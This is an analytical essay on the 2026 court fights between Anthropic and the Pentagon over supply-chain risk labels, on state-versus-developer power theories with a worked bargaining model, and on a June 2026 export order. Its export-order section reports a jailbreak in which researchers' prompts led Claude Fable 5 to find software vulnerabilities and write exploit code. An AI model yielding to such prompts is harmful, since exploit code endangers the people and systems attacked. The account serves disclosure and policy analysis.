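Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in negotiations, and in her view a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on a contract term.

The technical evidence also went against the Pentagon. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot reach models on military systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government did not contest this. It instead cited the risk that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but Lin pointed out that many defence suppliers could do the same. Anthropic differed from them only in having questioned the Pentagon and aired the dispute in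 public.

She concluded that officials had punished the company for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In his post, Hegseth condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Before that week, the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concerns about Anthropic. Officials had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth never told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

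Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they were applying different wording. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that they took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". By this definition, Anthropic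 manipulates its product whenever it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty", not merely a risk. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why.

This reasoning has a gap, because the two disputed restrictions were in the contract, not the model. The majority addressed this by holding that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might build such limits into Claude later. As evidence, Anthropic admits to training other restrictions into its models, and some of these had already stopped government users from completing tasks. The argument over the January operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The blocked tasks are the weakest part of this evidence. The incident the government cited repeatedly in California involved the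 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates, even though the government had dropped its claim about tampering with deployed models.

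Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract without labeling the company a national-security threat. According to the National Law Review, the majority answered that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have carried the same stigma. The majority noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion. It also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow and expensive system-by-system review of Claude's uses.

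On free speech, the majority found that Hegseth excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's years of campaigning for AI safety and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. The majority also held that, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly, it could exclude Anthropic first and let the company respond afterwards.

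The wording of the laws explains why the courts split over the meaning of supply-chain risk, but not why they split over retaliation. On that question, both courts applied the First Amendment to largely the same events. Lin gave most weight to what officials wrote in the week they acted, while the majority gave most weight to the years before. The majority thought the continuing negotiations suggested that Anthropic's speech had not bothered the Pentagon, whereas Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of the company and then quietly sign a deal. She was also reviewing the two social media orders, which went well beyond a purchasing decision and are the best evidence of an intent to punish.

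Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit, relying on the common rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had found no evidence of malice at the May hearing. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review gives the example of a software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay. Officials could call it a supply-chain risk because it could "deny" the government access.

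Katsas and Rao have a good textual answer. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Henderson replies that their reading makes the rest of the list pointless, because anyone who sabotages a program also manipulates it.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The Pentagon's case starts from the fact that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces and answers for what they do, and nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, the think tank that published *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who are accountable to the president and the public. If a vendor can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology, operations are at risk even when the vendor means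 no harm.

This concern is practical as well as constitutional. An officer using Claude to sort intercepted messages during an attack can't stop to ask whether Anthropic would call the task mass surveillance. If the Pentagon accepted such terms from one supplier, others could ask for their own, and officers would have to remember which uses were allowed for each model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important operations to fail. In his post of February 27, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

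Anthropic's case starts from the premise that a company is free not to sell its product. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could choose not to buy Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that can only withhold its own product has no veto over the military, particularly when there are many other vendors, as Hegseth told Amodei.

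The weapons restriction is also easy to justify on engineering grounds. A manufacturer that believes its product will fail in certain conditions ought to say so, and Amodei was saying that Claude would make lethal mistakes. The surveillance restriction depends more on a moral and political judgement, so it needs a different defence. In the police example, refusal was hard to defend because the legislature had specifically approved the search. A clause permitting "all lawful uses" is much broader, since it also allows uses Congress has never considered. In their *Unopposed Motion* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology sought to support Anthropic with a brief on why existing law is inadequate for AI surveillance.

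These positions are more compatible than the language used in February suggested. If a government won't accept a company's conditions and the company won't drop them, they can decline to do business. It is harder to say what the government may then demand of everyone else. The Pentagon can reasonably say that removing Claude from its systems achieves little if a contractor brings it back in. That argument supports a ban on Claude in Pentagon work, which is roughly what the § 4713 order imposes. It does not support Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every company that deals with the military, which his own lawyers did not defend in court.

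### What it cost each side

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the measures. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By September, according to Reuters, Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in business.

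Anthropic had a strong incentive to give high figures, but the government did not rebut the forecast. The rise in Anthropic's valuation shows that the dispute did not stop the company from growing. But it is weak evidence that the measures were harmless, because Lin had suspended most of them on March 26, less than a month after they began.

The government lost a tool that its own staff had praised. Within about a week of Trump's post, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management had cut off access to Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had told its teams to pause work that used it. Lin's March order halted these measures but did not cover the § 4713 designation, which the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend on April 8. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military purchases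 during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, and the Pentagon was apparently still removing Claude when the court ruled later that month.

Meanwhile, other officials were trying to get more of Anthropic's work. In April, the company announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials discussed with Amodei how they might collaborate on it. NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun deploying it. Lin thought nobody who really regarded Anthropic as a saboteur would have done this.

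Contractors have had to work out what the ban covers. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers said in California that the § 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The § 4713 order applies to products used "as part of the performance" of a contract. The National Law Review says it is unclear whether this includes an accounting system that runs on Claude, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

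### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument was that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Frazier (2026) also criticizes the ruling in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, writing that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of it and that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

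The administration opposed the request on November 18, telling the court that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to reconcile with a ruling that could apply to any supplier able to update its software. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent gives the other judges arguments to build on.

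The full court had not announced a decision by late November, and neither side had announced a settlement. The § 4713 order remains in force until one of those things happens. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying with it, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

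## Why might a government treat a powerful AI developer as a rival?

When officials designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of just ending its contract, they treated it much as governments usually treat hostile foreign firms. Commentators disagreed about whether any state would have reacted this way. A theory about the causes of war helps test their answers.

### An independent power base

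The bleakest explanation comes from Ben Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery days after the government announced the designation. Thompson begins with international law, which he calls fake because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. In his view, what a country can do depends on the force it can use, which is why nuclear weapons matter so much. The United States had just attacked Iran, but it could not do the same to North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons.

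Thompson then applies one of Dario Amodei's analogies to Anthropic. In January 2026, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. He grants that current models do not rival the military, but says nobody has argued more loudly than Amodei that AI is heading that way. The government therefore has reason to care about everything Anthropic does, not only what it lets the Pentagon do. Thompson sees two possible outcomes: either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about its models' use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

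He offers this as a description of how states behave. He called the designation an extreme measure and said he did not want Anthropic destroyed. But he distrusts Amodei's judgement and would rather the US government held such power if somebody must. A reader can accept his description without sharing these views.

The economics blogger Noah Smith starts from the state's monopoly on force, which Weber used to define the state. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Smith argues that if a private militia could defeat the army, the government could no longer make laws or protect anyone. American law therefore lets citizens own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Although he is a friend of Amodei, Smith thinks that a company in sole control of a superintelligence would rule the world whether or not it wanted to, and that any state would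 try to take control first. He sees "no third option" for the company besides submitting to the state or overthrowing it.

In The Frontier's podcast *Anthropic, State, and Utopia with Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan*, the guests discuss arrangements between anarchy and nationalization (state ownership and control of a company). Alex Karp, the head of the defence-software company Palantir, expects nationalization if Silicon Valley takes white-collar jobs and also refuses to support the military.

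The nuclear analogy explains why states take more interest in a technology as it becomes more powerful, but it fits the developers of 2026 poorly. Only armies buy nuclear weapons, whereas hospitals and software firms use the same models as the Pentagon. Smith himself points out that societies tolerate cars, which can kill a crowd, because strict control would devastate the economy. The owner of a nuclear weapon can also destroy a city, while Anthropic had only refused to let a customer use its product in two ways, and that customer soon turned to OpenAI. A company has little independent power if its customers can go elsewhere. The analogy would fit much better if one developer pulled far ahead and its model could disable a country's defences.

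Smith also imagines an angry teenager who gets an AI agent to order a lethal virus. That is a reason to license or monitor powerful models, but not to treat their developer as a rival, because the same risk would exist with a developer that obeyed every government request.

### Elected leaders or executives

In a post that Stratechery quotes, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He argues on democratic grounds that even a modest restriction in a supplier's contract gives executives decisions that belong to the state. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, for example, somebody must decide whether defence includes protecting a ship during an attack or stationing an aircraft carrier off another country's coast. If the supplier decides, voters can't remove the person responsible.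 Luckey admits that the American republic is imperfect, but he thinks it is still good enough to make these decisions without handing them to billionaires.

Someone also has to decide what "lawful" means. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told EconTalk (2026) that experts in defence procurement had described the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" as an abnormal contract term. He pointed out that a missile contract contains nothing like it. In practice, he said, the administration would decide what was lawful until a court stopped it. Luckey's argument therefore depends on the checks on how the administration interprets the law. Those checks are reasonably strong for a war that everyone can see, but weaker for a secret surveillance programme, because voters can hardly punish a president for something they don't know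 about.

Luckey's principle establishes who commands the military, but it also leaves open whether a company must sell to it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander argues that a company owes the state only obedience to the law, and that the law includes freedom of contract. He says that if the Pentagon found a statute compelling Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, the company should obey, or disobey openly and accept the punishment. He thought such open compulsion would be less bad than designating the company a supply chain risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), adds that Anthropic never challenged the government's power and only did what anyone may do, which is to refuse and accept the consequences.

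Thompson replies that refusing to sell is a form of power when nobody else sells anything comparable. Whether Anthropic was behaving like a rival or an ordinary vendor therefore depends on how badly the state needed Claude.

### A state that depends on its suppliers

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the state needs companies like Anthropic more than it would like. His explanation in Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, written while the Pentagon was still only making threats, draws on other scholars' work. Marion Fourcade and her co-authors have documented how governments lost their lead in information. The US Census Bureau and similar agencies once had more and better data than any company, but private firms now hold far more data and own the best tools for using it. Governments have also contracted out so many tasks that they struggle to perform basic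 functions alone, and some contractors' systems are so deeply embedded that officials can hardly remove them.

The Trump administration wanted both to give companies more of the government's work and to concentrate authority in the president. Farrell thinks these aims conflict, because every task that moves to a contractor makes the president more dependent on someone he doesn't command. Threatening the contractor is one way to regain authority. Alondra Nelson calls the administration's approach to AI "hyper-regulation" rather than deregulation, because officials use their own discretion instead of deliberating openly. For instance, the government buys stakes in companies, which lets it influence them with little oversight from Congress.

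Nikhil Kalyanpur's work is a warning to billionaires who welcome a more authoritarian government. In a democracy they risk the public turning against them, but under that kind of government they depend on the ruler's favour, which is harder to predict. Some of the Russian oligarchs who helped Vladimir Putin into power prospered, but only as long as they obeyed him.

Farrell concludes that Anthropic attracted threats because it was both politically unfriendly and increasingly essential. Friendly owners of essential systems, such as Karp and Elon Musk, should worry too, since they could fall out with this president or face a hostile one later.

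The Pentagon's dependence on private suppliers predates the Trump administration. During the war in Ukraine, the Biden administration feared that Musk would cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, called Musk, thanked him for his efforts, told him that cutting off the service would not end the war, and pleaded for a few weeks to draw up a contract. The Trump administration also faced a private supplier that could withhold something the Pentagon badly wanted, but it responded with threats.

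Later events support Farrell's point about dependence. Claude was the only large language model available on classified systems when the dispute began, by Ball's account, and the Pentagon was apparently still removing it more than six months later. Farrell's explanation of the motive is harder to prove, because an administration could resent a supplier's conditions without planning to discipline the industry.

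### What the punishment destroys

Ball's essay *Clawed* concedes more to the Pentagon than most of Anthropic's defenders do. In the passages that Noahpinion reproduces, he writes that it doesn't sound right for a private company to limit how the military uses technology, and that the military probably should not agree to such terms. But the Biden administration agreed to them, and so did the Trump administration until it changed its mind. In Ball's view, the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain publicly why such limits were unacceptable.

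Ball objects to what the government did instead. He writes that its message to every company and investor was "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He argues that if owners can lose a company for declining a sale, they don't really own it. He also sees a threat to free speech, because officials kept bringing up Anthropic's politics.

He told EconTalk that the damage would spread abroad. When he worked in government, foreign officials complained that American policy swung every four years. He would tell them to think of it as doing business with Microsoft, which was far more stable than Washington. They couldn't think of large Chinese technology companies that way, because everyone assumes the Chinese military can use them. Punishing Anthropic, he argued, makes American companies look more like Chinese ones. Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon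 Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* adds that the government had not designated any Chinese AI firm, so it had made American AI riskier for defence contractors relative to Chinese models that anyone can download.

Ball described the episode as part of the death of the American republic, but within a month a judge had suspended most of the measures, and Anthropic's valuation kept rising. A smaller company might not have survived that month, and courts can do little about informal pressure. Anthropic alleged that officials were calling its customers and urging them to leave, which Ball notes is very hard to sue over.

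Ball's and Thompson's views are partly compatible. States may well behave as Thompson describes, and a republic may still be one of the few kinds of state that can restrain itself. They disagree about whether Anthropic's refusal was ordinary commerce or an early challenge to the state. On the evidence of February 2026 it was commerce, because the worst the company could threaten the government with was the loss of a supplier. Thompson's argument works only if a government has a reason to act before a developer becomes dangerous.

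### The commitment problem

Research on war suggests one reason. War is wasteful, so there is almost always a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which two sides cannot make a deal because one cannot credibly promise to keep it after becoming stronger.

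Suppose one country is growing stronger than its neighbour. It can promise generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. If the neighbour expects its own position to weaken enough, it does better to fight while it still has the advantage. Acting against a rival now because it is expected to be stronger later is called preventive action. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way.

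A government might distrust a powerful AI developer even if it believes the developer's intentions are good. In Fearon's model, each side understands the other's motives perfectly and both would like to avoid war. They still can't trust each other to keep a deal, because the side that becomes stronger will have a reason to reopen it, whoever leads that side. Similarly, Amodei could be sincere in deferring to the Pentagon on military decisions, and officials could believe him, but they still wouldn't know what Anthropic would demand in five years.

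The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but with control of enough oil it could have driven hard bargains with a country that relied on that oil. Similarly, a government can see a developer as a rival without imagining a coup, if it imagines more telephone calls like Kahl's about something more important than satellite internet.

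The speed of the change also matters. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. A government would therefore have more reason to act against a developer that might gain a decisive lead within a year than against one that might do so over thirty years. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states, but the same reasoning can also apply to a state and a company.

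### A worked example

The following model adapts Fearon's to a government and a developer. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

The state and the developer are dividing control over a powerful AI system. Full control is worth 1 to the state in each period, such as a year. If they fight, the state prevails with probability *p1* now and *p2* later, and the winner keeps full control from then on. Conflict lowers the state's payoff by *c* in every period. The state discounts the future, valuing a benefit in the next period at only *d* times the same benefit today.

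If the state acts now, it can expect *p1* − *c* in every period. The total value today is

(*p1* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

If it waits, the most the developer can do to please it is to concede everything in the first period, which is worth 1. After that the developer is stronger. It will concede only enough to make fighting not worth the state's while, which is *p2* − *c* per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

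1 + *d*(*p2* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

Comparing the two values shows that the state acts now when

*p1* − *d*·*p2* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

Let *p1* be 0.95, *d* be 0.9 and *c* be 0.3. The state then acts if it expects *p2* to be below about 0.91.

| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p2* = 0.85, no credible promise | 6.5 | 5.95 | Acts |
| *p2* = 0.93, no credible promise | 6.5 | 6.67 | Waits |
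| *p2* = 0.85, developer credibly promises the state 0.65 per period | 6.5 | 6.85 | Waits |

In this example, a fall in the state's probability of winning a later conflict from 0.95 to 0.85 is enough to make it act, even though it would still be very likely to win. The loss of bargaining power is permanent, while the developer's full concession lasts for only one period.

Raising the cost of conflict has little effect on when the state acts. If *c* doubles to 0.6, the threshold for *p2* falls only from 0.91 to 0.88, because a state that waits will face the same high costs later, and the developer will take advantage of that. Patience matters much more. A less patient state, with *d* at 0.5, acts only if it expects *p2* to fall below 0.6. A president who thinks no further than the next election may therefore tolerate a developer that career security officials want to stop.

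Both sides would gain from the promise. When *p2* is 0.85, a developer that is free to choose will concede only 0.55 per period, but the state needs a little over 0.61 to prefer waiting. If the developer conceded about that much, it would keep 0.39 per period from the second period on, which is worth roughly 3.5 today if it discounts the future at the same rate. Fighting now would give it a one-in-twenty chance of full control, worth 0.5 before subtracting any losses from the fight. The developer would therefore gladly make the promise, but would have difficulty getting the state to believe it.

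Fearon points out that a rising power can also give away or limit the sources of its new strength, which in this model would make *p2* fall less. Anthropic had partly done this by giving up control of the AI models it delivered to military systems. It could not as easily give up control of models it had not yet trained, which were the ones that worried the D.C. Circuit majority.

Even a developer's offer to slow down may look like a bid for power. When Amodei later proposed slowing frontier development, Thompson called the plan unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI, according to the summary in Stratechery's *Government Organizations*.

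### Where the model misleads

The model of preventive action fits the 2026 dispute less well than Thompson's argument suggests. A state that acts preventively is worried about a rival's future power, so a concession now doesn't satisfy it. But the Pentagon would have settled for a single clause. It settled for one with OpenAI, whose models could become just as powerful, and it kept negotiating with Anthropic even after the designation.

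A concern for reputation explains this behaviour better. Fearon notes that a leader may fight a damaging war over a small matter to stop other opponents from concluding that he will make concessions to avoid one. That fits Judge Lin's view that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Ball also seems to have thought that officials cared about appearances. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ball warned against describing the narrower, formal designation as the government backing down, because that might provoke officials to go further.

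Hegseth's first announcement is the best evidence for a preventive motive. It would have barred Pentagon contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all Pentagon contractors, and Anthropic rents computing power from them, so the ban would have crippled Anthropic's ability to train future models. The § 4713 order that remains in force does not have that effect.

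The model also treats the state as a single actor. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were seeking more of Anthropic's work. Divisions like these can restrain a government, but Powell describes how shifts in power between factions inside a state can also lead to fighting that a unified state would have avoided. An official who feared that a rival department would gain from working with a developer might want to punish the developer even if doing so hurt the country as a whole.

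More importantly, companies are subject to courts. Fearon's problem arises because no third party can enforce agreements between states. Courts can enforce a developer's contract with the government, so the developer's promises have some credibility as long as the courts can make it pay. That protection would fail only if the developer became strong enough to ignore a judgment. The model therefore fits the future Smith imagines better than it fits any company in 2026.

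The courts also protect the developer, which so far seems to have needed them more than the government has. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two restrictions and later demanded their removal. Ball's concern for property and the rule of law is partly about this second commitment problem, that the state, as the stronger party, can reopen a deal it has made. If a government can take whatever it wants once a developer has made itself dependent, the developer has less reason to cooperate.

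The model also overstates what the state gains by winning. In the model, a victorious state gets the full value of the technology, but a government that breaks a developer may lose the engineers and be left with an ageing AI system. Suppose that control after a conflict is worth only 0.6 per period instead of 1. When *p2* is 0.85, acting now is worth 2.7 and waiting is worth 2.89, so the state waits. Breaking one developer also doesn't stop the others, including those in China.

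Finally, officials have to estimate *p2*, and some of their evidence comes from the developers themselves. When a chief executive compares AI with nuclear weapons, a government that believes the comparison has reason to lower its estimate. Agreement about the technology would not necessarily reduce the conflict, since preventive war in Fearon's model occurs partly because both sides agree about how power is shifting.

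### Any government or this one?

Any government would dislike relying on a supplier that could refuse it in an emergency. The Biden administration had this worry about Starlink, and the Trump administration had it about Claude. Governments can respond by writing firmer contracts, keeping a second supplier or maintaining some capability of their own. These precautions cost money every year, and Powell shows that states sometimes fight to avoid paying indefinitely to deter a threat. For now, the precautions are far cheaper than destroying a leading AI company. They would stop working if one developer got far ahead of all the others, and a government of either party would then probably seek control of it.

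Commentators have begun to see the pattern elsewhere in the industry. Jensen Huang's 32 years as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia ended suddenly in November 2026. *2026.46* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026) summarises a piece in which Andrew Sharp called the downfall inevitable because Huang had spent four years, during parts of the Biden and Trump administrations, putting his own judgement above the government's. This is one writer's interpretation of one man's career, but it is the kind of case we would expect if Thompson's theory were right.

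The government chose to insist on "any lawful use," however. Two administrations had accepted Anthropic's restrictions, and Ball says the change came after Emil Michael reviewed the existing contracts. The punishment depended even more on who was in office. Another administration might well have cancelled the contract without trying to cripple the company. Luckey's argument doesn't require punishment either, because elected leaders can keep full command of the military by refusing a supplier's terms and buying from somebody else.

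Farrell's account best explains the events of 2026 because it covers both the dependence that any government would feel and this government's choice to make arbitrary threats. Thompson's account is more useful as a forecast for a time when a developer could actually defy the state.

One administration's methods can still outlast it. Later presidents can use the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 unless the full court or Congress changes it, and Ball thinks American policymaking has grown more arbitrary with each administration. Farrell asks what a Democratic administration in 2029 might do with similar powers over Palantir, whose software the government will by then rely on even more. Democrats who objected to the treatment of Anthropic might find it convenient to dictate terms to Palantir.

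## How can a government take control of AI development without owning it?

Governments control many companies that they do not own. A bank belongs to its shareholders, but regulators decide how much capital it must hold and can remove its managers. In 2024, a group of AI governance researchers predicted that the United States would gradually gain this kind of control over frontier developers, a process they called soft nationalization. They defined it as a government using a wide range of policy levers to increase its control over an industry's direction, impact and applications, without taking full ownership.

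The definition covers almost any regulated business, since the researchers count ordinary contracts and reporting duties as levers of control. A more informative test is which of a developer's main decisions the state can change: what to train, when to release it and who may use it. In 2026, the US government changed when two developers released their models and who could use them. As far as the public record shows, it did not tell either company what to train.

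### Tools, from requests to takeover

US officials have seven main tools, which the table orders by how much they can compel.

| Tool | Legal basis and who decides | What it can compel | Use on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | No law needed; the White House asks and the company agrees | Nothing directly | Early access to models; the September 2026 Accord |
| Procurement terms | Contract and purchasing law; the agency that buys | Conditions on government work, including contractors' work | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
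| Required testing | A new federal statute, or state law | Tests or audits before or after release | No federal use; Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Licensing | A new federal statute | Government approval before release | No statute, but officials have "approved" a model |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; the Commerce Department | A licence before foreign nationals get access | Anthropic, June 2026 |
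| Compulsory production orders | Defense Production Act; the president or a delegate | Priority for government orders | A threat against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Takeover | Probably a new act of Congress | Anything the owners could decide | None |

Voluntary commitments are quick because they don't require a law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework supporting the order was confidential, and in September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a federal process for reviewing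 frontier models must be public.

The Defense Production Act gives the government much more leverage, though its reach over AI is uncertain. It clearly lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. It is less clear that he could use it to make a company retrain a model without its restrictions, since the retrained model would be a different product. The Biden administration used another part of the Act, on gathering information from industry, to make developers report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement in January 2025.

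A government could take over an AI company without changing who owns it. In December 1917, President Wilson took control of the railways under a wartime statute, and the government ran them until 1920 while the shareholders kept their shares and received compensation. President Truman had no such statute when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court made him return them. A president who wanted to run an AI company would therefore have a much stronger legal position with authorization from Congress.

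A government's most coercive tools can be easier to use than its milder ones. A licensing law would need majorities in both houses and would probably include published criteria and a right of appeal. A cabinet secretary can impose export controls by letter under existing law.

### The export order of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

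At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too, because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even when both people are in the same San Francisco office.

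When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, the company cut off all users, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but called the order a misunderstanding. It objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow flaw, and said the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

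The flaw was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the models, so officials and competitors could repeat the tests. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside Lutnick's own department, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

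The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and the public had access to the same model behind filters. Officials learned within three days of release that somebody had got past a filter. They couldn't know at first how much further others might get, and they could reverse a suspension more easily than an attack on a power grid. The case weakened once tests showed that the same information was available elsewhere, and it does not explain why Lutnick gave no reasons.

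The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) identifies two grounds for the order. One is a section of the 2018 export law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the model's reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the regulation is about particular countries, and nobody had used it to restrict every foreign person.

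Commerce also had to treat remote use of a model as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if they didn't hand over the technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic, which had taken the Pentagon to court in March, negotiated instead. It had filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to sell shares to the public, so a long fight over its best product would have been expensive.

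On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. This let some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use the model again, while Fable stayed offline. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

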